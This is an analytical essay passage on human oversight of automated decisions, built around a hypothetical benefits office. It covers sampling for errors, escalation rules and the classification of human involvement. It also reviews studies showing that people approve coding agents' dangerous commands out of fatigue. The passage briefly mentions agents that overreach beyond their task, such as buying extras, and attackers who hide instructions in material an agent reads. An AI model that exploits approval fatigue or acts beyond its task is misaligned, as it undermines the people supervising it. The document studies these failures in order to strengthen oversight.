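Reading every file achieves little because there are 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even if officials rarely change a correct decision to a wrong one, those mistakes offset most of their corrections. The random files show that extra time alone doesn't help. The improvement depends on flags that pick out half of the errors. Even if officials caught only 30 per cent of the errors in the flagged files, the net gain would be 520.

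However, the other 2,000 errors are in the 90,000 files that nobody opens. Officials who read everything would have fixed about 600 of these errors. Someone who thinks every family is owed a person's judgement can fairly object that these 600 families are left with wrong decisions so that there are fewer errors overall.

### Correcting cases and judging the system

Checking random files is an inefficient way to find errors to correct, but it shows how often the system is wrong. In the example, 20 per cent of the flagged decisions are wrong, compared with about 2 per cent of the rest. A manager who saw only the flagged files would think the system's error rate was five times higher than it is.

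At an error rate of 4 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 files estimates the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000)). If the office had decided beforehand to stop the system at an error rate above 2 per cent, this sample would show that the limit had been exceeded. If the limit were 3 per cent, it would not, because the true rate could be 2.8 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many files. At 40 minutes a file, the sample of 1,000 uses a tenth of the review hours.

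The sample may also reveal a common cause of errors that can be fixed. Suppose misread back payments cause half of the 4,000 errors. About 20 of the 40 errors in the sample would then have that cause, and fixing the income rule would prevent 2,000 errors a year, more than the officials correct by reading flagged files.

Correcting cases and judging the system are different jobs. To correct cases, officials need the files most likely to be wrong and the authority to change the result. To judge the system, the office needs randomly chosen files, reviewers who haven't seen the system's answer, and a manager who can change the system or stop it.

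Readers who check a sample make mistakes, and these matter more as the system improves. If only 10 decisions in 1,000 were wrong, readers who caught 80 per cent of errors and wrongly objected to 1 per cent of correct decisions would report about 18 errors, and about 10 of those decisions would be correct. A second reader should therefore check every decision that the first one calls wrong. A sample can also miss a rare problem. If an error affects 50 families a year, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them is among the 1,000, so the office has to rely on complaints and appeals to find such errors.

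### Choosing which cases reach a person

An escalation rule determines which cases the system must hand to a person. The obvious rule, handing over cases the system marks as uncertain, can miss errors, since a system may not mark a wrong decision as uncertain. The benefits software, for example, does not mark a back payment as uncertain, because it adds up the money correctly.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how little this rule can achieve. Yan built a classifier that sorts a software agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and simulated a ban on each kind of action. The classifier let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped. Sending its low-confidence answers to a person reduced this to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent.

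Escalation can also depend on facts about the case. Section 31a of Book X of the German Social Code lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person has stated and the automated procedure would not pick up. If the mother wrote "the €900 is arrears" on her form, an office under this law could not ignore it, but she would have to know that it was worth mentioning.

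Whoever writes the rule for selecting cases for human review also decides whose errors officials look for. Germany has had fully automated tax assessment since 2017, and officials must check by hand the returns that a risk management system flags. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, the flags are meant to prevent tax evasion, and the technical details are secret. Secrecy makes the rules harder to cheat, but it also stops outsiders from checking them. If a benefits office copied this approach, its officials would review families it might be overpaying but might never see the case of a family it had wrongly refused.

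### Reversible steps, delays and stopping in time

People can leave more to a system when they can undo what it does. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which software agents help scientists run computations. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because doing so could change the agent's own permissions, and it must always ask before submitting a job.

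The benefits office could follow the same pattern. The system may look up records and grant claims by itself, but a refusal takes effect only after a delay. The office first sends the family a notice that it counts their income as €2,100 and will refuse the claim in 14 days unless they reply. The mother, who knows more about the €900 than any official, can then correct the mistake. Anyone already receiving the benefit would keep it in the meantime, so the office would overpay some people.

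German law requires a hearing of this kind before an authority interferes with someone's rights. It makes exceptions for large numbers of similar decisions and for adjusting income-related benefits to changed circumstances, which are probably the decisions an office would most like to automate.

The power to stop a system is useful only if the warning comes early enough to act on. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when its software detected her, 5.6 seconds before the crash. It misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left. The driver was looking down, but even an attentive driver could have done little with a warning that late.

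An office can give itself earlier warnings. An office that refuses 20,000 claims a year sends about 91 refusals each working day. The software could hold every letter until the next morning and stop automatically at 120 refusals until a manager has looked at them, so nobody would have to watch a screen all day.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. If an agent writes to a landlord to check a tenant's rent, the landlord learns that the tenant has claimed benefits, and that can't be reversed the way a payment can. The agent should have to ask a person before sending the letter, even though sending it costs nothing.

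### A formal classification of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how much a person can affect the computation. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a query to an outside source, called the oracle, and continues with the answer. In their account the person is the oracle, and she receives a "real query" only if different answers leave different results possible. Being able to stop the program doesn't make a query real, because stopping produces no result.

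- **Trivial monitoring.** The program makes no real queries, and the person can only let it continue or stop it. A route planner that shows a driver one route to accept or reject works this way. (In mathematical terms, the program computes a total function that doesn't depend on her.)
- **Endpoint action.** The program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and her answer is the result. The planner shows several routes and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
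- **Involved interaction.** The program makes more than one real query, possibly without any fixed limit. The driver and the planner work out together when to leave, where to stop and which roads to take. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

A benefits official who can block a refusal but can't grant the claim is only monitoring. If she can choose between granting and refusing, she is taking an endpoint action. If the software prompts her to decide whether a claimant's €900 is regular income, then whether a lodger's rent counts, and uses each answer in its calculation, she is involved. Chiodo and colleagues think EU law currently accepts endpoint action where it should encourage involvement.

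They also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. In an involved interaction, each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes several small ones. But when the calculation uses many human answers, it is hard to tell which of them led to a bad result. With an endpoint action, it is clear who made the final choice, but she may not know how the program arrived at her options.

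This tendency is plausible, but Chiodo and colleagues argue for it informally and don't derive it from the mathematics. The benefits office could record the official's answers and rerun the calculation with one of them changed. If the family qualifies when the €900 is counted as a one-off, the official's answer about the €900 made the difference. This would be harder with a system that keeps learning. A clear final choice also doesn't establish responsibility, because the person who made it may not meet the knowledge condition.

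The classification is also a poor guide to how well a person can use her influence. Chiodo and colleagues point out that answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to making one choice from a list of more than a million routes, which no driver could read. The classification covers only one computation at a time, so it leaves out the influence of a manager who samples 1,000 files and has the income rule changed, although she may affect more decisions than any official.

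### Agents that take many small actions

Software agents make approving each step much harder. Suppose the office uses an agent that takes 12 actions for each claim, such as looking up a tax record, asking for a document or scheduling a payment. That adds up to 1.2 million actions a year. Approving them at ten seconds each would take over 3,300 hours, about a year's work for two officials, not counting time spent reading files.

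Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from programmers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes when programmers' agents stop to ask for approval. Some ask before every action, some ask only before leaving a "sandbox" (a closed-off area where they can do little damage), and some follow rules the user has written.

People who are constantly asked for permission tend to give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people notice a dangerous one. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89 per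 cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they might have been more careful at work. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant confirmation, but notes that it still misses 11 per cent. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

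People who are generally careful still seem to approve some actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions this way. Only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

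Requests for approval are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but it doesn't show the user what the script will do.

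People pay more attention to larger and more meaningful questions. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected "diffs", side-by-side displays of what has changed, were less likely to let through several of the riskiest kinds of action. The benefits agent could therefore show an official one page per claim, with the evidence it used, the letters it would send and the resulting decision, instead of asking her 12 separate questions.

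These figures also suggest that the formal classification can overstate human control. A programmer who answers 200 requests from an agent in an afternoon can change its course with any answer, since an agent usually tries another way when refused. The exchange therefore counts as an involved interaction, the category with the most human influence, even if she approves nearly everything by reflex.

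### Rules written beforehand

Standing rules, like those in a normative agenda, are supposed to spare people this stream of requests. Yan tested them with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others decided only on the ten that an automated reviewer referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the task. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

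The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent for those asked to approve each action and 54 per cent for those with the automated reviewer. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The groups did not differ reliably in how much control they said they had.

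This is weak evidence against standing rules, because most of the rules participants wrote didn't decide anything in advance. The few "never" rules blocked everything they covered. Some participants may have been glad to have the $12 travel insurance that Yan counted as excessive, and late recruits all went to the group that wrote rules. The study still suggests that a director who writes "ask an official" throughout her instructions has only postponed the decisions.

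### Whether agents weaken the people who supervise them

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that current agents damage the abilities their supervisors need. Nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand, so people have to supervise agents as they run. But agents produce more plans, messages and intermediate steps than anyone can read, and the supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. She starts approving requests without thinking. Over time she does less of the work herself and loses the skill to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moments when she has to step in.

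They add that the process may reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful supervision even harder.

Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, which supports the claim about fatigue but doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence for a lasting loss comes from other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and none of the studies they discuss shows the whole loop happening.

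One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives this objection some support. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but people mostly interrupted to supply information or corrections, or because the agent was slow, so the interruptions don't show that they would notice something dangerous.

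Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent acts. They recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, presenting related actions together, and having employers drop output targets that penalise careful checking. They also want supervisors to do the underlying work regularly without the agent. At the benefits office, the people who read the random sample would get this practice, because they decide each claim from the full file.

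### Evidence that people are still in control

An office that has cut its case-by-case work should be able to show five things.

1. The error rate stays below a limit that the office set beforehand. Independent readers estimate it from random files, including ones that no official opened, and report it separately for each type of claim.
2. Officials still catch errors late in the day and after a year in the job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter, or disagreements that become rarer, without any sign that the system has improved. They warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. If the office rewarded long reviews, officials could simply leave files open.
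3. Someone can stop the system in time. The office can test this without warning, by asking a manager to halt refusals and counting how many letters still go out. Officials then have to decide urgent claims by hand for a day.
4. New instructions change decisions. If parliament excludes child maintenance from income on 1 March, test claims from that date should come out differently.
5. Wrongly refused families get their money back. The office follows each wrong refusal in the sample until the payment arrives, and finds the other families with the same problem.

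The list leaves out low override rates and officials' feeling of control, because both can occur when nobody really supervises the system. An office that fails the first test needs to fix or stop the system, and adding reviewers would be a poor substitute. An office that fails the third has automated faster than it can react, and should lengthen the delay before refusals take effect. Decisions that nobody can reverse, such as some removals of children from their parents, can't pass the fifth test, so the case for having a person decide each one remains strong.

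## Whose values and interests should the system follow?

An office that knows how often its system is wrong still has to decide which mistakes matter most. A director who has to cut spending may worry about overpayments, while a family that lives on benefits will worry about losing them. Both worries are reasonable, and the software can't fully satisfy both.

### Where values enter a system

Measurement alone can't settle any of the following choices about the benefits office's software.

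- **The goal.** The office could ask for software that finds every entitled family, or software that finds overpayments.
- **The outcome predicted.** No record says who was dishonest, so engineers may train the software to predict which claims officials stopped in the past. If those officials distrusted the self-employed, the software will single them out too.
- **The data.** *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) discusses an imaginary welfare system that uses low income and irregular work as signs of vulnerability. Errors in the same information can do severe harm, and official records are often late or incomplete.
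- **The threshold.** Somebody decides how sure the office must be before it stops a payment.
- **The exceptions.** The office might never stop a payment to a household with a newborn until an official has read the file.
- **The route of appeal.** Someone has to gather the evidence and live without the money in the meantime. *Just AI Governance* says that the applicant shouldn't bear too much of this cost.

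### Nine to one

The threshold is the easiest of these choices to examine, because it can be calculated. Suppose the software reviews existing payments and estimates the chance *p* that each one is improper, meaning the family isn't entitled to it. Let C1 be the loss from wrongly stopping a payment and C2 the loss from missing an improper one.

1. If the office stops the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1.
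2. If it keeps paying, the expected cost is *p* × C2.
3. Stopping is therefore better when *p* × C2 is greater than (1 − *p*) × C1, which is the same as *p* > C1/(C1 + C2).

If wrongly stopping a payment is nine times worse than missing an improper one, the threshold for stopping a payment is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. Suppose the software accurately estimates the probability that a payment is improper as 0.95 for 100 payments, 0.7 for 200 and 0.1 for 700.

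| | Nine times worse (threshold 0.9) | Equally bad (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 100 | 300 |
| Proper payments wrongly stopped | 5 | 65 |
| Improper payments missed | 210 | 70 |

Both columns use the same software and data. Moving from nine to one catches 140 more improper payments and takes money from 60 more families who are entitled to it. The office could not determine which column is right by collecting more data.

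Somebody chose the ratio of nine, perhaps without noticing. Classification software often defaults to a threshold of 0.5, and an office that keeps it is treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Anyone who knows the threshold can calculate the ratio by dividing the threshold by one minus the threshold, so a threshold of 0.75 implies a ratio of three. A family's lawyer could then ask the director why the office thinks a wrongful stop is only three times as bad as a missed overpayment. The director can defend the number if she chose it, or if she can name the body that did and give its reasons, but she has no reasons to give if an engineer left the default in place.

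The director also shouldn't choose the number alone, because her budget shows the improper payments but not the unpaid rent. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a firm that audits applicants who may be cheating. When audits wrongly flag some honest applicants, the firm prefers more auditing than is best for society. This is a theoretical result about firms, but a benefits office has a similar incentive if it doesn't bear the harm from its false accusations.

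One could ask the public instead. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) gave respondents short scenarios about passenger screening, with zero to four criminals found and one to 30 false alarms, and asked whether they would put catching criminals or the privacy of innocent passengers first. The benefits office could use the same method. If most people would stop ten payments when one of them is proper, but not when two are, they think a wrongful stop is between four and nine times as bad as a missed improper payment.

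With a single ratio, the office still treats all families alike. A household with savings can get by for a month without the benefit, while another may lose its home, so the office might need a higher ratio for people with no other income.

### From a value to a requirement

In value-sensitive design, designers identify the values at stake and build the technology around them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this approach in their account of meaningful human control. They say that moral aims should shape a technology during design, when they can still make a difference. The aims should eventually become requirements that engineers can work to. Designers usually first turn the aims into norms about what people or systems ought to do, then derive the requirements from those norms.

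Security, in the sense of being able to count on having enough to live on, could lead to the following.

- **Value.** Families should have security.
- **Norm.** The office's mistakes must not leave a family without money for rent or food.
- **Requirements.** The software may hold back at most a fifth of a payment until an official has read the family's reply. A family that reports it can't pay its rent gets an emergency payment within two working days. The office accepts a photograph of a bank statement as evidence.

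Writing the steps down helps protect the value later. If an engineer wants to drop the emergency payment to simplify the software, she can see which norm the payment serves and whom to ask.

But the same value can lead to different norms. Another office could care just as much about security and decide that every new claimant must get an answer within a week, which would lead to quite different software. The norm above is also based on the assumption that mistakes will happen, and is meant to limit the damage. *Just AI Governance* takes a similar position, judging a welfare system partly by how little its errors disrupt people's lives and livelihoods.

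### Values, interests and procedures

People can share a value and still have opposing interests. Values are things people think are worth protecting, such as security or honesty, while interests are what particular people stand to gain or lose. The mother, the director and the contractor could all sincerely believe in security, but the mother has an interest in her rent money, the director in staying within budget, and the contractor in renewing its contract.

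Procedures for reaching a decision, such as hearings, votes and appeals, can protect interests that nobody thought of when writing the rules. Suppose a woman leaves a violent husband, moves to a refuge and claims the benefit from there. The software sends its letters to the address in her tax records, where he still lives, and one of them mentions the refuge. The designers never imagined this, so no requirement covers it. But the woman can protect herself if the office lets people object to anything about how it handles their claims, and if the official who hears the objection can stop the letters the same day.

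An online appeal form that makes people pick a reason from a list won't help someone whose situation the rules didn't anticipate, since whoever wrote the list didn't anticipate it either. Appeals also favour people who know their rights and have the time and confidence to use them, so an appeals procedure can't replace good rules.

### Who should choose

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives the example of a pilot supervising an autopilot, who can act for everyone on the plane because they all want to land safely. But when a system affects millions of people in different ways, having an expert supervise it doesn't determine whose interests the expert should serve. Rahwan therefore wants to combine human supervision with a social contract, in which society settles the trade-offs between values and agrees who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens.

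Rahwan calls this "society in the loop". Citizens would express their expectations through elections, surveys and civil society groups, engineers would turn those expectations into software, and others would check whether the software complied. Citizens would not handle the details, just as they don't write most regulations. Rahwan points out that regulators already make such trade-offs. Nobody wants a speed limit of zero, for example, even though it would prevent all road deaths.

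Several groups could choose the benefits office's ratio, and each has a weakness.

Officials have seen many cases, but may disagree with one another without realising it. Designers make the choices that nobody else has made. *Which Humans?* (2025) points out that the computing research community has historically lacked broad representation, so its members may not know much about living on benefits. Legislators have democratic authority, but Rahwan notes that they can't always put their expectations in a form engineers can use. For example, an act that requires benefits to be "fair and efficient" doesn't set a threshold.

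Claimants know best how much harm is done when benefits are wrongly stopped, and other people are poor at guessing their views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when paid to guess accurately. But claimants also have an interest in the result, and taxpayers can fairly ask for a say.

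Researchers can survey the whole public on a large scale. Rahwan and colleagues collected over 30 million decisions about what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. However, a majority could vote to treat an unpopular minority harshly, and benefit claimants are often unpopular. Rahwan's scheme therefore also requires society to identify fundamental rights that the system must respect.

The benefits office could divide the work. Parliament would set the rights and a maximum rate of wrongful stops, a panel of claimants and other taxpayers would recommend a ratio within those limits, and the director would adopt it in public and answer for it. The panel might not agree on a ratio, but at least everyone could see the number in dispute.

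### How a food charity built its algorithm

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how people connected with a charity designed an algorithm together. The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipient of each donation, sometimes more than 100 times in a day, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas.

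Over a year, the process involved 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. It had four steps.

1. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty, size, recent donations and other factors. Software learned a model of her preferences from these choices.
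2. Participants could also write their own rules, giving points to each factor.
3. The 15 who completed every session compared the two models and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients and the software added up the votes. With three recipients, a model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. A member of staff sees the 12 recipients with the most points and makes the final decision.

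Participants thought the groups should have different amounts of influence. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Since there were only three staff members, each had about five times as many votes as someone from a recipient organisation.

Lee and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from zero, when every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one organisation gets them all. The index was 42 for the algorithm and 68 for the staff's actual choices. The algorithm also sent more food to poor areas and shortened the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

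This is encouraging, but it was a simulation, and the charity had not yet used the algorithm. The simulation also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random produced an even more equal distribution, with an index of 32, and the researchers did not compare the algorithm with one that experts had designed alone. The clearer benefit was that people learned where they disagreed. Staff discovered that some of them favoured large organisations and others medium-sized ones. They had also assumed volunteers cared mostly about short trips, but only some did.

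The method of asking also affected the answers. One staff member put poverty and income first when she wrote rules, but when she chose between pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and favoured short trips. She decided the choices represented her better. A volunteer or donor might have decided the opposite, so what counts as the participants' values depends partly on the method.

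The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually knew nothing about how the charity worked, and that it had no contact details for them. Staff at the food pantries and shelters spoke for them instead.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a more recent project in which residents from outside the established cultural scene reviewed applications for cultural funding and allocated the money with a co-designed algorithm. They took part both as individual voters and in groups. The algorithm divides the money into virtual budgets and funds an application only if its supporters' budgets can cover the cost. A "voting receipt" then shows where the support came from.

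Suppose 20 residents each control €20,000, and five want a festival that costs €80,000. They can pay €16,000 each and hold it even if the other 15 would have voted against it. This is a good way to share money between projects, but it can't set the benefits office's threshold, because a minority of the panel can't apply its own threshold to a fifth of the claimants.

### When reasons do not settle the choice

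A group may agree on its values and still find that they don't determine what it should do. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the philosopher Atay Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracking those reasons is not enough if they support several options and none is best.

Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, but it usually doesn't.

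The benefits office could face this problem if it had one emergency grant and two applicants, a family whose boiler has broken in January and a man in a shelter who needs a deposit for a flat. More information might help, but the office could know everything relevant and still be able to justify either choice.

Kozlovski considers three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track.

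- **Track only good reasons.** This is Veluwenkamp's proposal. It excludes prejudice against the man in the shelter, but both applicants still have good reasons on their side.
- **Limit the situations and reasons that the system deals with.** This is the purpose of a moral operational design domain. The office could exclude the applicants' nationality, for example, but the remaining reasons may still leave the choice open.
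- **Rank reasons by how proximal or distal they are.** Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a system should follow a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. If every reason had a precise value on such a scale, the system could always reach an answer. Kozlovski objects that the precision would be artificial, because there may be no common unit for measuring warmth against a home of one's own.

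Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply that they only need to order reasons by how distal they are, not give each one a precise value. But an order doesn't help when the conflicting reasons are equally distal, as preventing illness and ending homelessness seem to be.

The office could proceed in at least three ways. One is to make a vague term more precise, for instance by deciding that "greatest need" means the greatest risk to health in the next month. The family would then get the grant. This makes decisions consistent and lets people see the rule beforehand, though the office should admit that another definition would have been just as reasonable.

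The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person can instead commit to one of the options and so create a new reason to choose it. This is plausible for someone choosing a career, because she has to live with the result. It is less convincing when an official chooses between two strangers, because the official's commitment gives the man in the shelter no obvious reason to accept the result.

Finally, the system could abstain and leave the choice to a person. Kozlovski warns that the system would be much less useful if it abstained often. The person would also need some way to choose, so abstaining mostly determines who chooses.

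All this affects answerability. If a system recommends giving an organ to one patient because she is younger, her doctor can't justify the choice just by citing her age, because the other patient may have been waiting longer. Kozlovski argues that the doctor would need to know which trade-offs the designers had built in. The benefits director could tell the man in the shelter that both claims were strong and that the office had decided in advance to put health first. The director could also tell him who had made that decision, so he would know whom to argue with if he still disagreed.

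The ratio of nine may be a choice of this kind. Eight would give a threshold of 0.89 and ten would give 0.91, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that one of them is correct. In such cases, it matters less which number was chosen than who chose it and whether the people affected had any influence.

### Consultation without influence

The people affected often have little influence, even where an organisation has consulted. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined official documents about Allegheny County's child-welfare scoring tool. The county described meetings with "key external stakeholders". The people it named included its own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The documents do not show that the designers considered the concerns researchers recorded among affected families.

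Other projects rely on people who speak for those affected. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups mapped the effects of a city's automated system. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes workshops about fairness with employees of Kiva, a non-profit that arranges small loans. The employees' ideas of fairness tended to match the interests of the outside groups they worked with.

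There are good reasons to include people such as ombudsmen. They have seen hundreds of complaints, and claimants may be afraid to criticise the office that pays them. But ombudsmen do not lose their rent money if the system fails, and their employers may influence what they say. If ombudsmen take part instead of claimants, the office should at least ask some claimants whether they agree.

An office can also consult the right people and then ignore what they say. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue". Those who stay away may be busy, or they may be refusing to endorse a system they oppose. *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that abstaining can itself be a form of participation, so the office shouldn't treat an empty meeting as consent.

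*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found no shared principles behind the many projects that call themselves participatory, so it is more useful to ask what the participants could change than whether a project uses the label. If the benefits office has already signed the contract, claimants may only be able to influence details such as the wording of the refusal letter. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, criticise governance that leaves marginalised communities with little power until after harm has occurred. Claimants would have more power if the office consulted them before buying the system, paid them for their time, and published each request with its answer. They should also be able to say that the office doesn't need the system, which Green's democratic approval process would allow.

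More participation won't remove disagreement, and Lee and colleagues don't know how well their method would work with polarised groups. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty, but that is probably better than trusting it by mistake.

### Checking that a system follows its values

Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair system, called Smart Check, for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city did data protection, human rights and ethics assessments, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) says that a citizen council gave "valuable input", but not whether the input changed anything. The city then tried the system on real applications. The pilot showed that it was still not fair and effective, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's introduction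 to an investigation by three news organisations. The register says that the city stopped using the system in September 2023.

The city learned something from the pilot that it had not learned from the assessments. The benefits office likewise has to look at what its system does, and it could start with the threshold. Suppose caseworkers who can't see the ratings check a random sample of 300 payments that the software rated at about 0.9. About 270 should be improper. If only 225 are, the true chance is 0.75, and the office is treating a wrongful stop as three times as bad as a missed improper payment, regardless of its policy.

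The office should repeat this for different groups. If a rating of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance for employees but 60 per cent for the self-employed, the ratio is nine for employees and only 1.5 for the self-employed, a difference nobody would have chosen openly.

The panel that recommended the ratio could also judge some real cases without knowing what the system did. If the panel often disagrees with the system, either the engineers misunderstood the panel's recommendation or the members did not foresee what it would mean in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest using their participants' models in a similar way, to audit an algorithm from several points of view.

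Finally, the office has to check whether its requirements serve the value they are meant to serve. It could phone every family whose payment it wrongly stopped and ask whether they had missed their rent. If 40 families in a year had missed it, even though each got its emergency payment within two working days, the software would be meeting its requirements but the families would still lack security. The office would then have to pay faster, or wait until an official has read the family's reply before holding back money.

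## Does naming a responsible person protect the public or supply someone to blame?

The benefits office could make one named person responsible for all these checks. She would have to explain any wrongful refusals, so she would have a motive to look for their causes early. A refused family would also have one person to ask, instead of being passed between departments.

But the motive helps only if she has the power to act on it, and she can't give a useful answer unless she knows what went wrong. If the office names someone without that power or information, it may make as many mistakes as before but now have an employee to discipline for them.

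### The moral crumple zone

A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can end up protecting the technology in a similar way, even if nobody planned it. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame for something she had little control over, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

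One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot and some automatic protections switched off, leaving the pilots in control. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled.

The plane's design made this mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

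French investigators found several causes, including the sensors, the way the plane gave feedback, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots contributes to this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Flight 447's autopilot met that standard, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. Yet two of the three had done most of their flying in Airbus planes, where pilots spend more time monitoring the computers than flying.

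Elish studied a few famous accidents and their news coverage, so the article doesn't show how often operators take undeserved blame. It also discusses an exception, the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, which the press blamed on the computer. The public didn't hear about the overdoses until nearly two years after the first one, when the manufacturer was already known to be at fault. The technicians had also had almost no way of noticing the malfunction. Operators are probably more likely to be blamed when an accident makes news immediately and they were visibly at the controls.

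### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, but wrote before the official investigation finished. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

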